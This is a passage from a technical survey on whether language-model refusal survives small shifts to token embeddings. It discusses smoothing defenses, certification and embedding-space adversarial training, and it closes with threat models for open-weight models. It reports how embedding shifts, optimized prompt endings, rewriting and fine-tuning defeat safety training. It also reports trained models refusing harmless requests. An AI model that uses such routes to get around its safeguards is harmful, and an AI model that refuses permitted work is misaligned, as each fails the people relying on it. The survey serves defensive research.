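They also added noise to each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary separately, and at most 0.4% changed. Some changed even at α = 1 with L = 512, a shift of only 0.026. Random noise that small is unlikely to cross a face unless another embedding lies within about 0.003. The affected tokens in Llama-2 include "multiple" and "focus", common words that almost certainly occur in the 5,200 texts, where nothing changed. Rounding errors in the distance calculation may therefore explain the changes better than near-identical embeddings.

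Jain and colleagues conclude that NEFTune mostly shifts vectors without turning them into different tokens. Training with this noise still changed how GPT-4 rated Llama-2-7B's answers against those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 preferred Llama's answers 64.7% of the time, up from 29.8% without the noise. The researchers suggest that noise keeps the model from memorizing the exact wording of its training data. These tests used exact embeddings, so they don't measure how the trained model responds to shifted ones.

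NEFTune trains a model to give the same answer at random points around a prompt as at the prompt itself. With refusals in the training data, this would train average-case coverage directly. But Jain and colleagues used ordinary instruction data. They caution that further training with noise may have affected Llama-2-Chat's ability to avoid toxic output, and they didn't rigorously test toxicity or refusal. If refusal got worse, the noise might not be the cause. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%.

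### One word at growing noise levels

A researcher tested how far the embeddings of ten ordinary words, including "trumpet", "thief" and "DNA", can move before GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, stops treating them as those words. For each word, the researcher made 100 randomly shifted copies of the embedding at each of seven distances, from 0.1 to 4.6. GPT-J then completed a sentence beginning "A typical definition of", with the shifted embedding in place of the word. The researcher counted how many of the 100 definitions at each distance contained an expected keyword.

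More than 95% of GPT-J's token embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the average embedding, so the largest shifts were almost five times that distance. Recognizable definitions gradually became rarer as the shifts grew, but a few still appeared at 4.6. By the geometric estimates for random noise, nearly all these vectors would still decode to the original word under the Euclidean rule, so the definitions deteriorated well inside the cell.

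In a second version, the researcher moved each shifted vector back to the word's original distance from the average embedding, keeping its direction from that average. Recognizable definitions then disappeared at much shorter noise lengths, and almost none remained once the original noise was longer than about 2. GPT-J responded differently to the two versions of a vector, even though a cosine rule measured from the average embedding would assign both to the same token.

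The researcher also tested 1,000 random points about as far from the average as real tokens are. Nearly 94% of the definitions fell into four generic groups, and most described a member of some group of people. Each point lies in some token's cell, but its definition seldom related to a particular word. If the same happens with the key word of a harmful request, large noise may erase the harmful meaning, and a reply without a refusal would be weak evidence about safety.

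Noise on every token can also disrupt the model's general use of language. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* tested small models with 384 coordinates per embedding. Noise of 0.25 per coordinate, or about 4.9 per token, raised perplexity 776-fold on Wikipedia text and 413-fold on simple books. A training penalty meant to make attention more stable reduced these increases to 365-fold and 131-fold.

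### Smoothing as a defense

Random noise can also serve as a defense against prompts that get around safety training. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RESTA, which makes ten copies of a prompt and adds independent noise to the user's part of each, leaving the developer's instructions and the chat markers unchanged. For each of the first 20 tokens of the reply, the model predicts a token from every copy, and a majority vote decides which one to use. The model then writes the rest of the reply from the original prompt without noise. This limits the extra computation, and it relies on the observation that a reply that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

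The researchers tested RESTA on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-chat with published prompts that other researchers had optimized to defeat refusal. Llama-3-70B judged whether the answers were unsafe. The table also shows two measures of usefulness: how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to reference answers from Vicuna, and how often the model followed instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

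| Model and source of the prompts | Unsafe answers | Answers preferred | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, optimized endings, σ = 0.8 | 94% → 9% | 61.5% → 57.7% | 47% → 31.4% |
| Vicuna, optimized endings, σ = 1.0 | 94% → 2% | 61.5% → 50.3% | 47% → 27.5% |
| Vicuna, rewriting by another model, σ = 0.4 | 84% → 50% | 61.5% → 60.5% | 47% → 44.4% |
| Vicuna, rewriting by another model, σ = 1.0 | 84% → 30% | 61.5% → 50.3% | 47% → 27.5% |
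| Vicuna, random search, σ = 1.5 | 96% → 44% | 61.5% → 59.2% | 47% → 34.8% |
| Llama-2, random search, σ = 0.05 | 69% → 0% | 51% → 48.9% | 38.3% → 36.8% |

The values of σ aren't directly comparable because the rows use different kinds of noise. In the first four rows, the noise only stretches or shrinks each embedding along its own direction, so σ is the typical length of the whole shift. In the last row, the noise is at right angles to the embedding and σ applies to each of 4,096 coordinates, which gives a shift of about 3.2. In ordinary Gaussian noise, σ also applies to each coordinate, so values between 0.01 and 0.04 give shifts of about 0.7 to 2.9 in Vicuna's 5,120 dimensions. Over that range, protection against the optimized endings ranged from almost none to complete.

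If the embeddings have a length of about 1, most of these vectors probably still decode to the original tokens. Under the cosine rule, noise along an embedding's own direction changes the token only if it reverses the vector. At σ = 1.0, that would happen to about 16% of tokens.

RESTA's results are encouraging for average-case coverage. The model gives an unsafe answer at the exact embeddings of most of these prompts, but a vote among random points nearby often produces a safe one. The unsafe regions around many of these prompts therefore seem narrow in most directions. They are wider around the prompts that another model rewrote, where half or nearly a third of the answers stayed unsafe.

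The results are much less informative about ordinary harmful requests, which these models usually refuse without any noise. The unsafe-answer rate also doesn't distinguish refusals from garbled replies, and the drop in followed instructions suggests that strong noise disrupted Vicuna's replies. For Llama-2, randomly changing 2% of the characters and voting in the same way also reduced unsafe answers to zero, so the benefit there wasn't specific to embeddings. The prompts were designed to defeat the models without RESTA, so the test doesn't establish how well RESTA would work against prompts optimized for the noisy version.

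### Refusal under random noise

The best available substitute for a direct test is to add noise to the weights. Chen and colleagues measured models' performance on several benchmarks, including AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, as they moved all the weights in a random direction. Performance stayed almost the same up to a certain distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged at a noise size of 0.01 per weight. This confidence level requires 44 successes in 44 independent draws, since 0.9⁴⁴ is just below 0.01.

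A model's weights include its embedding table, so noise added to all the weights also shifts the embeddings. In Qwen2.5-7B, noise of 0.01 on each of 3,584 coordinates shifts every token embedding by about 0.6. If the noise covered all the weights, as the researchers' definition implies, refusal survived this random shift together with changes to the rest of the network. This is reasonable evidence for average-case coverage at that noise size. However, each token received the same shift wherever it occurred, and the size of the shift relative to Qwen's embedding lengths is unclear. Results also varied by model: Mistral's safety score collapsed at a much shorter distance than its basic language ability did.

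In the worst direction, all abilities collapsed at the smallest distance that Chen and colleagues plotted. They argue that this implies a similar weakness to input shifts, because changing the embedding table can give the first layer the same input as changing the input vectors. That is correct for changes to the table, but a damaging change to a later layer may have no equivalent input shift. The argument therefore doesn't establish that refusal fails inside a token's cell.

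The network's layers may correct many random shifts. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated hidden states in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models away from their natural positions and measured how far apart the results were after further layers. The layers compressed differences more around natural hidden states than farther away, so small errors there tend to shrink.

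A deliberate shift can still move a hidden state from one such region to another. Finlayson and colleagues found separate regions for refusal and compliance in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and moving the hidden state at a single token position into the refusal region made the model decline a harmless request. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) reports that small shifts in hidden states can also make safety-trained models give unsafe answers.

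These findings are only indirectly relevant to token embeddings. A shifted embedding enters the model before the first layer, but Finlayson and colleagues found their clearest patterns in the middle layers, with exceptions in the early layers of some models.

### From random samples to a guarantee

Certification proves that a behavior holds at every point in a stated region. This rules out even the failures that, according to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), current search methods may miss.

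One way to do this starts from random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a classifier decides between two options by majority vote over Gaussian noise, its decision can't change within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the input. Here σ is the noise per coordinate, p is the probability that a noisy copy gives the majority decision, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For a language model, the two options could be refusing and not refusing. R then limits the combined shift of all the prompt's tokens.

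Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 noisy copies of a prompt. With 99.9% confidence, the refusal probability p is at least 0.993, which gives a certified radius R of about 2.46σ. Covering an inner radius of 0.55 embedding lengths therefore requires a σ of 0.22 embedding lengths. In 4,096 dimensions, that noise is about 14 embedding lengths long at each token, and a random shift of that length changes the token half the time. Even 100,000 straight refusals would reduce the required noise only to about 9 embedding lengths. To certify this radius, the model would have to keep refusing a request that the noise had almost completely obscured.

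The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote, so the same model without the vote could still comply at some point within R. RESTA's ten copies are far too few for a useful guarantee. Even if all ten agree, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on p is only 0.501, which makes R practically zero. Hase and colleagues present RESTA as an empirical defense, not a certified one.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) rejects Gaussian noise as unsuitable for discrete text and bases its guarantees on randomly removing parts of the user's request. Such guarantees hold up to a certain number of changed tokens, rather than a certain distance moved by each vector, so they don't cover a prompt in which every vector shifts slightly.

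### Proofs about the network itself

Another way to certify a region of inputs is to work through the network's calculations and bound every output the region could produce. This requires no vote, so the result applies to the original model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* does this for boxes in which every coordinate of every token embedding may change by up to ε.

At ε = 0.002, the method certified BERT-tiny's output for 95 of 100 sentences from film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative. A search for damaging shifts changed the output for two of the 100, so at most three stable sentences went uncertified. For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the method certified the most likely next token for 20 of 50 texts. That number rose to 45 when the method compared the token only with the rest of the 20 most likely tokens.

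These boxes are small even compared with the gap between the two closest tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary, which differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of that gap, or 7–13% of the way to the midpoint, and the share is smaller for most other tokens. In Euclidean distance, though, a certified box in 128 dimensions extends about 11 times as far toward its corners as toward the centers of its faces.

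The certificates for whole networks are also not strict proofs, because they use random samples to estimate how far the network departs from a linear approximation, then multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The researchers searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and ε and found none, which makes a large error unlikely but doesn't rule one out.

Larger models make certification slower and less precise. In GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the researchers tested whether each attention head in the second layer kept attending most to the same token. At ε = 0.0005, they certified this in 41% of cases, while their search for a change found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. An 8-billion-parameter chat model is more than 20 times as large, and refusal is harder to certify than one label or one next token. A proof would have to cover whole replies,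 because a model can word a refusal in many ways or begin with one and then comply.

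## Adversarial training in embedding space: the radius that is trained

Continuous adversarial training teaches a model to refuse a harmful prompt even after the prompt's embeddings have moved a set distance in the most damaging direction. It is a direct attempt at worst-case coverage within a cell, but the distances are short. In Llama-3.1-8B, the training radius is about 13% of a typical cell's inner radius. Models trained this way resist many attacks written in ordinary text, although such text lies far outside the trained region. The papers on these methods report no tests at distances between the training radius and the face of the cell.

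### Training against the worst shift

Each training step has two parts. For a harmful prompt with embeddings E, a search first looks for the shift δ that makes a harmful reply h as likely as possible:

δ* = the δ that maximizes log p(h | E + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

An ordinary update then changes the model's weights to reduce the loss

L = −½ log p(s | E + δ*) + ½ log p(h | E + δ*) − log p(a | q)

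Here s is a safe reply, q is an ordinary question and a is a good answer to it. The terms push the model toward the safe reply and away from the harmful one at the shifted embeddings, and toward good answers on ordinary questions. This is a min-max problem in which the search maximizes the probability of the harmful reply and the update lowers it. Since every update changes the model, the search has to start over for each batch.

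Training shifts only the embeddings of harmful prompts and leaves those of ordinary questions unchanged. Without the ordinary questions, a model can reduce the loss by refusing everything. The term for the harmful reply, log p(h), has no lower limit, so a model could keep reducing it even as everything else gets worse. Developers therefore nearly switch this term off once it falls below a cutoff.

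The search usually takes ten gradient steps, which find a damaging shift but not necessarily the worst one. A model may refuse under the shift the search found but comply under another within the same radius, so the training is meant to cover the worst case but doesn't guarantee it.

### CAT and CAPO

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for chat models and called it CAT. The weights in the loss above come from that paper. The safe reply was always "Sorry, I can't do that", and each batch contained seven ordinary questions for every harmful prompt.

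They also introduced CAPO, which needs no ordinary questions. It compares the model under training with the original model p₀, which receives the prompt without a shift:

r = log [p(s | E + δ*) / p₀(s | E)] − log [p(h | E + δ*) / p₀(h | E)]

The loss is (r − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for r is 2. The trained model should then favor the safe reply over the harmful one about 7.4 times as strongly as the original did, even at the shifted embeddings. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, so training does little to push the model toward refusing everything.

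The researchers tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests on which two kinds of text attack succeeded, before and after training. The last column covers 40 harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story".

| Model and method | Optimized endings | Rewriting by another model | Harmless requests answered |
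|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

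With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The drop for optimized endings is large in every model. Rewritten prompts are a harder test, and CAT hardly helped Phi-3-Mini or Mistral against them.

The embedding shifts produced the gains. When the researchers trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but without any shifts, the success rate of optimized endings fell by only 2.5 points in one model and rose by 2.5 points in the other. For Gemma, a single search step was enough to reduce the rate from 70% to 7.5%, though it reduced general ability somewhat more than ten steps did.

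Shifting embeddings also takes far less computation than searching for harmful text. Finding one shift takes 20 forward or backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains against optimized text. Over a whole run, R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. The difference in cost is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on a later method, estimates that training Zephyr costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

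### How far the radius reaches into a cell

Xhonneux and colleagues measured ε relative to the average length of a model's token embeddings. In their main text, ε is 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini. The typical inner radius in Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.58 embedding lengths. By that standard, the training radii cover 9% to 17% of the distance to the nearest face.

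This comparison mixes models, since Jia and colleagues' survey of embedding tables includes none of the five. The radii for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini are also uncertain. An appendix lists 0.3 for both models with CAT, and 0.1 and 0.05 with CAPO. A radius of 0.3 would be 52% of 0.58. If Gemma 2B is as anisotropic as Gemma 7B, that radius might extend past the nearest face.

Jia and colleagues measured the embedding table of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and *MixAT* trained the same model with ε = 0.075, which allows a comparison within one model. *MixAT* took most of its settings from CAT, so its ε is presumably also relative to the average embedding length.

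| Cell in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Inner radius | Share covered by ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbor cosine, equal lengths | 0.58 | 13% |
| Same, counting near-zero rows as tokens | 0.50 | 15% |
| Median token, least favorable lengths | 0.47 | 16% |
| 99th percentile, equal lengths | 0.40 | 19% |
| 99th percentile, least favorable lengths | 0.37 | 20% |

Training thus covers between an eighth and a fifth of the distance for nearly all the tokens in the survey. The share is larger for tokens with shorter-than-average embeddings, because their cells are smaller but ε is the same. For under-trained tokens, a ball of radius 0.075 would extend far beyond the cell, but these tokens rarely appear in harmful training prompts.

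Training could protect against random shifts much longer than ε. By the linear estimate of the refusal margin, a model that withstands worst-case shifts of 0.075 for one token would also withstand typical random shifts 64 times as long, or about 4.8 embedding lengths, well beyond the nearest face. The margin is unlikely to stay linear that far, and a shift that long may garble the prompt. Still, training in a small ball could plausibly cover most random points in a cell but not the worst-case points near its faces.

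### Why a small ball helps against changed text

No text attack stays inside the trained region. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing a token with its nearest neighbor typically moves the vector by 1.15 embedding lengths, which is 15 times the training radius. Replacing it with an unrelated token moves it by about 1.4 embedding lengths, or 19 times the radius. Any protection against changed text therefore depends on training against small shifts generalizing to large ones.

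A linear estimate suggests why this can work. A worst-case shift points directly against the gradient of the refusal margin, while a token replacement can only move the vector to another embedding in the vocabulary. If those embeddings are unrelated to the gradient, the cosine between an embedding and the gradient is typically about 1/64, and the largest cosine among 130,000 tokens is about 4.4/64, or 0.07. The most harmful replacement then lowers the margin about as much as a direct shift of 0.07 embedding lengths, even though it moves the vector 20 times as far. Training radii of 0.05 to 0.1 are about that size.

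The estimate is rough because the margin may not be linear over 1.4 embedding lengths, and some words surely affect refusal more than a random direction would. The estimate also covers only one replacement at a time, whereas rewriting a prompt changes nearly every token and often the apparent purpose of the request. This difference fits CAT's weaker results against rewriting.

Xhonneux and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding shifts correlated almost perfectly with the loss under optimized endings (r = 0.99). But their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models. The versions also differed in training settings that affect refusal in general, and those differences alone could produce a strong correlation.

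### A theory from in-context learning

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, derive a mathematical link between shifted vectors and changed inputs. They study a much simpler model, a single attention layer that uses only products and sums. Its prompt consists of N examples, each a point x with the label y = w·x, followed by a new point whose label the model must predict. An embedding matrix W turns each point into a vector.

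During training, an adversary shifts the vector of each example by up to ε. In the test, the adversary instead changes the last M points themselves, by up to ρ each, before the model embeds them. These points stand for harmful text at the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given W, a larger ε makes the fraction smaller, so training against larger shifts of the vectors lowers the upper limit on the error from changed inputs.

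The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions: the points follow a normal distribution, the weights start from a special symmetric form, and training minimizes an upper bound on the loss rather than the loss itself. The embedding also can't have more dimensions than the input. A language model meets this last condition if each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, because there are more tokens than embedding dimensions. Swapping one token for another then shifts the input by a distance of √2.

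A smaller bound on the error doesn't have to mean a smaller error. In Fu and Wang's solution, the model's predictions shrink toward zero as ε grows, whatever the prompt contains. The constant in the bound comes from the average squared label, which is the squared error of a model that always predicts zero. The proof also drops a term that would lower the bound for correct predictions. The bound therefore favors models that ignore their input, and a chat model that did this might refuse everything. So the theory is a plausible explanation for the direction of the effect, but it can't identify a good training radius for a real model.

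The bound also suggests that robust models should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang turned this into a method called ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to the CAT loss:

β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the average singular value of the embedding table. They trained six models with ε = 0.05 and tested them on 100 harmful requests, with five replies to each prompt. To measure usefulness, another model compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model, correcting for length. Each cell of the table gives the original model, then CAT, then ER-CAT.

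| Model | Optimized endings succeed | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% → 16.4% | 76.9% → 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% → 7.6% | 91.0% → 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% → 15.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% → 2.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% → 16.8% | 91.1% → 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% → 16.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% → 40.4% |

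ER-CAT kept Vicuna and Mistral much more useful than CAT did and made Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 somewhat more robust, but it made Llama-3.1-8B's answers considerably worse. The penalty may not explain the gains, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5, and the lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. Changing β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect, which also suggests that the penalty did not play a strong role.

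This training adjusted the embedding table, which the original CAT experiments did not, so the trained models' cells may differ from the original models' cells. Fu and Wang don't state whether their ε is relative to embedding length. If it is, ε covers about 9% of the distance to the nearest face of a typical cell in the original Llama-3.1-8B.

### Later methods and their radii

Latent adversarial training shifts the hidden states instead of the input embeddings. Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Sheshadri and colleagues then aimed the shifts at specific harmful replies. The training radius is a distance between hidden states, so one can't express it as a share of a cell. Shifting an embedding also changes the hidden states that follow, so this training might cover part of a cell indirectly.

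The results of latent adversarial training vary. *MixAT* reports the share of requests on which at least one of several text attacks succeeded. For Llama-3-8B, this share was 90% in the original model and 40% in a published version trained with the method. *MixAT* also reports a rerun of the training with the public code, which lowered the share only to 67.5%.

MixAT itself keeps a radius of 0.075 but moves the center of the ball. For half of the training batches, it first paraphrases the harmful prompts in persuasive language and then searches for the worst shift around each paraphrase. The trained region is then a collection of small balls around many texts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B separate the effect of the paraphrases from that of the shifts:

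| Training | Optimized endings | Rewriting by another model | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Shifts only (CAT) | 20% | 75% | 82.5% | 73.2% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 92.4% |
| Both (MixAT) | 5% | 10% | 12.5% | 59.2% |

The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Training on embedding shifts protected mainly against optimized endings, while training on paraphrases protected mainly against rewritten requests. One would expect this if training within a small ball generalizes to a few changed tokens but not to a new text. Training on both did better than training on either alone. In the five other models, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% to 52.5% of requests after MixAT and on 67.5% to 95% after CAT.

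Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the radius unchanged. Their method, WARDEN, can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT and gives more weight to prompts with higher adversarial loss. A prompt with adversarial loss Lᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(Lᵢ/τ), so a small τ concentrates training on the hardest prompts, while a large τ weights all prompts nearly equally. WARDEN also has a parameter called ε, but it limits how unequal the weights can be rather than distance in embedding space.

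WARDEN helped most where the original method had left many failures. In Mistral-7B, the average success rate of four kinds of text prompt fell from 44.1% with CAPO to 20.6% with CAPO and WARDEN, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. In Zephyr, the average success rate also fell by about half, from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. MixAT had already left few failures in Llama-3-8B, so adding WARDEN reduced the average only from 3.1% to 1.25%, a difference of three successful prompts.

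### Beyond the training radius

Xhonneux and colleagues found that their trained models were more robust than the originals to embedding shifts within the training radius, but that shifts of unlimited size overcame refusal in every model. They ran the unlimited test to check that the search worked properly, since a defense can look strong merely because it makes the gradients uninformative.

These results don't show how robust the models are at the distances in between, including at the face of the cell. Like the earlier soft-prompt experiments without a size limit, the unlimited test doesn't show whether the vectors stayed in their cells. Fu and Wang, *MixAT*, and Zhang and colleagues measured robustness only with text.

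The protection against changed text suggests that worst-case refusal might continue well past the training radius, but it is weak evidence that worst-case refusal extends to the nearest face, at 0.58. Text attacks can move only toward other tokens' embeddings, whereas an embedding shift can go in any direction. By the linear estimate above, a direct shift to that face would lower the margin about eight times as much as the most harmful token replacement.

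### What a larger radius might cost

A developer could close the gap by raising ε to the inner radius, but existing results suggest that this would make the model less useful. Fu and Wang trained Vicuna and Qwen2.5 with radii from 0 to 0.1. With CAT, Vicuna's usefulness fell rapidly as the radius grew, while ER-CAT was less sensitive to the radius. If they kept their usual ten steps of length 0.01, a shift could reach 0.1 only if every step went in the same direction, so a full shift of 0.1 may have a greater effect than they measured.

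Xhonneux and colleagues give conflicting accounts of their test. They say in the main text that larger radii make Gemma more robust and less useful, but they say the opposite in the appendix. Their other results don't show which is right. If the appendix is right about the radii, Phi-3-Mini answered only 65% of harmless requests after CAT at a radius of 0.3, while Gemma answered all of them.

Even the current radii often make models refuse too much. In the table for Llama-3.1-8B, adding embedding shifts to paraphrase training cut the share of harmless requests answered from 92.4% to 59.2%. The amount of over-refusal depends on more than the radius. Three Zephyr models trained with MixAT, differing only in random seed, answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the XSTest requests. Another, trained with shifts only on paraphrased prompts, answered 94% and still resisted most attacks. Fu and Wang found that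 Vicuna's preference rate fell to 23.6%, instead of 36.7%, with the stricter cutoffs of the original CAT experiments.

The wording of the training data matters too. Most harmful requests in the training data are commands, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained models refused some harmless commands but answered the same requests phrased as polite questions. R2D2 was the most affected, answering only 42.5% of the harmless commands.

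There may also be parts of a cell where a model shouldn't refuse. The soft-prompt experiments suggest that some points in the cells of a harmful prompt may affect the model much as a harmless request does. Training it to refuse there would teach it to refuse inputs it can hardly tell apart from harmless ones. And since the training shifts only harmful prompts, a model might learn to refuse prompts because their vectors are unusual. None of these papers tested harmless requests with shifted embeddings, so it's unclear whether the trained models would still answer them.

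## Which threat models for open-weight models make the cell matter

Refusal throughout a token's cell matters most when an outsider controls the model's input vectors and someone else, such as a reviewer, relies on the text those vectors decode to. Few uses of open-weight models meet both conditions. People who type into a chat service can't send vectors, while those who run the weights on their own computers have no reviewer to get past and can remove refusal more easily by fine-tuning.

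Three questions pick out the cases where the cell matters:

1. Can an outsider supply vectors instead of text?
2. Does anyone check the text that the vectors decode to?
3. Is there an easier route to the same result?

A token's cell, the set of vectors that decode to that token, matters only if someone checks the decoded text. Without that check, an outsider has no reason to keep a vector in its cell, and a model that refused everywhere inside the cells could still comply just outside them.

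### Checking the text or replacing the vectors

A server that accepts vectors can pass their decoded text to a filter and then give the model the original vectors. Alternatively, it can give the model the decoded text itself by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding, which is known as snapping.

With the first method, the filter and the model receive different inputs, and the difference can be any in-cell perturbation. Snapping removes it. If e is a token embedding and δ is an in-cell perturbation, then

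snap(e + δ) = e

A vector inside its original cell snaps back to the original token, so the model responds exactly as it would to the text. A vector outside that cell snaps to a different token, which the filter can read.

Accepting only token IDs has the same effect as snapping and takes less computation. The client sends an integer for each token, and the server looks up the vector. Snapping has to compare each vector with the whole embedding table. For 130,000 tokens and 4,096 coordinates per vector, that takes about 530 million multiplications, or roughly 7% of the computation an 8-billion-parameter model does per token.

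Both defenses leave the model with the weaknesses it has on ordinary text. A client who picks the token IDs can also split words in unusual ways, and Tang and colleagues found that some of these splits produce more unsafe answers than the usual split of the same text. The server can prevent this by converting the IDs to text and running the tokenizer again. It should also avoid snapping by largest dot product, because that rule can change even an ordinary prompt.

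The main drawback of snapping each vector to its nearest token is that it disables legitimate soft prompts. In the skill-transfer experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, most of the trained vectors were still closest to the token they started from, so snapping would undo most of the training. There are exceptions, such as the soft prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, which kept most of their benefit after snapping.

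Snapping would also interfere with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds itself vectors that lie between tokens. In *CoTS* (2026), the model's next input combines the token it has just chosen with information about other likely tokens. The strength of this extra signal depends on the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the two best candidates:

α = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, α is one third, and it cannot exceed one half. Snapping these vectors would discard information about the other candidates. An operator can avoid this by snapping only the vectors that clients send.

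A server can also reject vectors instead of replacing them. Rounding an embedding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, moves it by at most 0.4% of its length. A server could refuse any vector farther than that from the nearest token embedding. The accepted region around each token embedding would have about a twentieth of the radius used to train Llama-3.1-8B against embedding shifts. The check would still block most soft prompts, but the client would get an error message instead of an answer to a changed prompt.

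### Seven settings

| Setting | Can outsiders supply vectors? | Does anyone check the decoded text? | Easier route | Fitting defense | Does the cell matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | No | The input is already text | Rewording the request | Text filters, output monitoring | No |
| Weights on one's own computer | Yes | No | Fine-tuning | None that the user can't remove | Only for audits |
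| Server that accepts vectors | Yes, if enabled | Only if the operator adds a check | Unpatched software, a local copy | Token IDs only, or snapping | Yes, if the model gets the original vectors |
| Shared soft prompt | Yes | Yes, if reviewers read the nearest tokens | Sharing an altered model | Tests of behavior | Yes |
| Redistributed checkpoint | Yes, through the embedding table | Rarely | Changing other weights | File hashes | Rarely |
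| Images and audio | Yes, through an encoder | There is no original token | Often this route is the easier one | Masking, output monitoring | No |
| Private inference | Yes, by design | Often impossible | Running the public weights locally | Output monitoring, if the server can read the output | Rarely |

### Text-only services and local copies

In a text-only service, the server's tokenizer and embedding table produce every vector, so users can reach only exact token embeddings, even if they have downloaded the same model. They may still find text that the model fails to refuse, so the operator needs to filter prompts and answers. These filters can miss a well-disguised request, but users can't turn them off.

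People who run an open-weight model themselves can turn off its external filters. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this trivial for anyone with access to the model. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove safeguards.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of the available routes. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, scoring the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. It counted only results in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, while shifting the embeddings had a comparatively mild effect on models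 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Requiring the shifted vectors to stay in their cells could only have weakened that attack further.

Fine-tuning also takes less compute. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning took at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the model, compared with 600 of each for an embedding search. Someone who wants a local model that doesn't refuse therefore has little reason to search for vectors, let alone vectors that decode to a particular text.

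No defense against vectors fits this setting, because the user controls the server. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole scientific or engineering domains from the training data can be a more durable safeguard than refusal. But a model that lacks the knowledge may still answer well if a user supplies a relevant textbook or paper.

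### Servers that accept vectors

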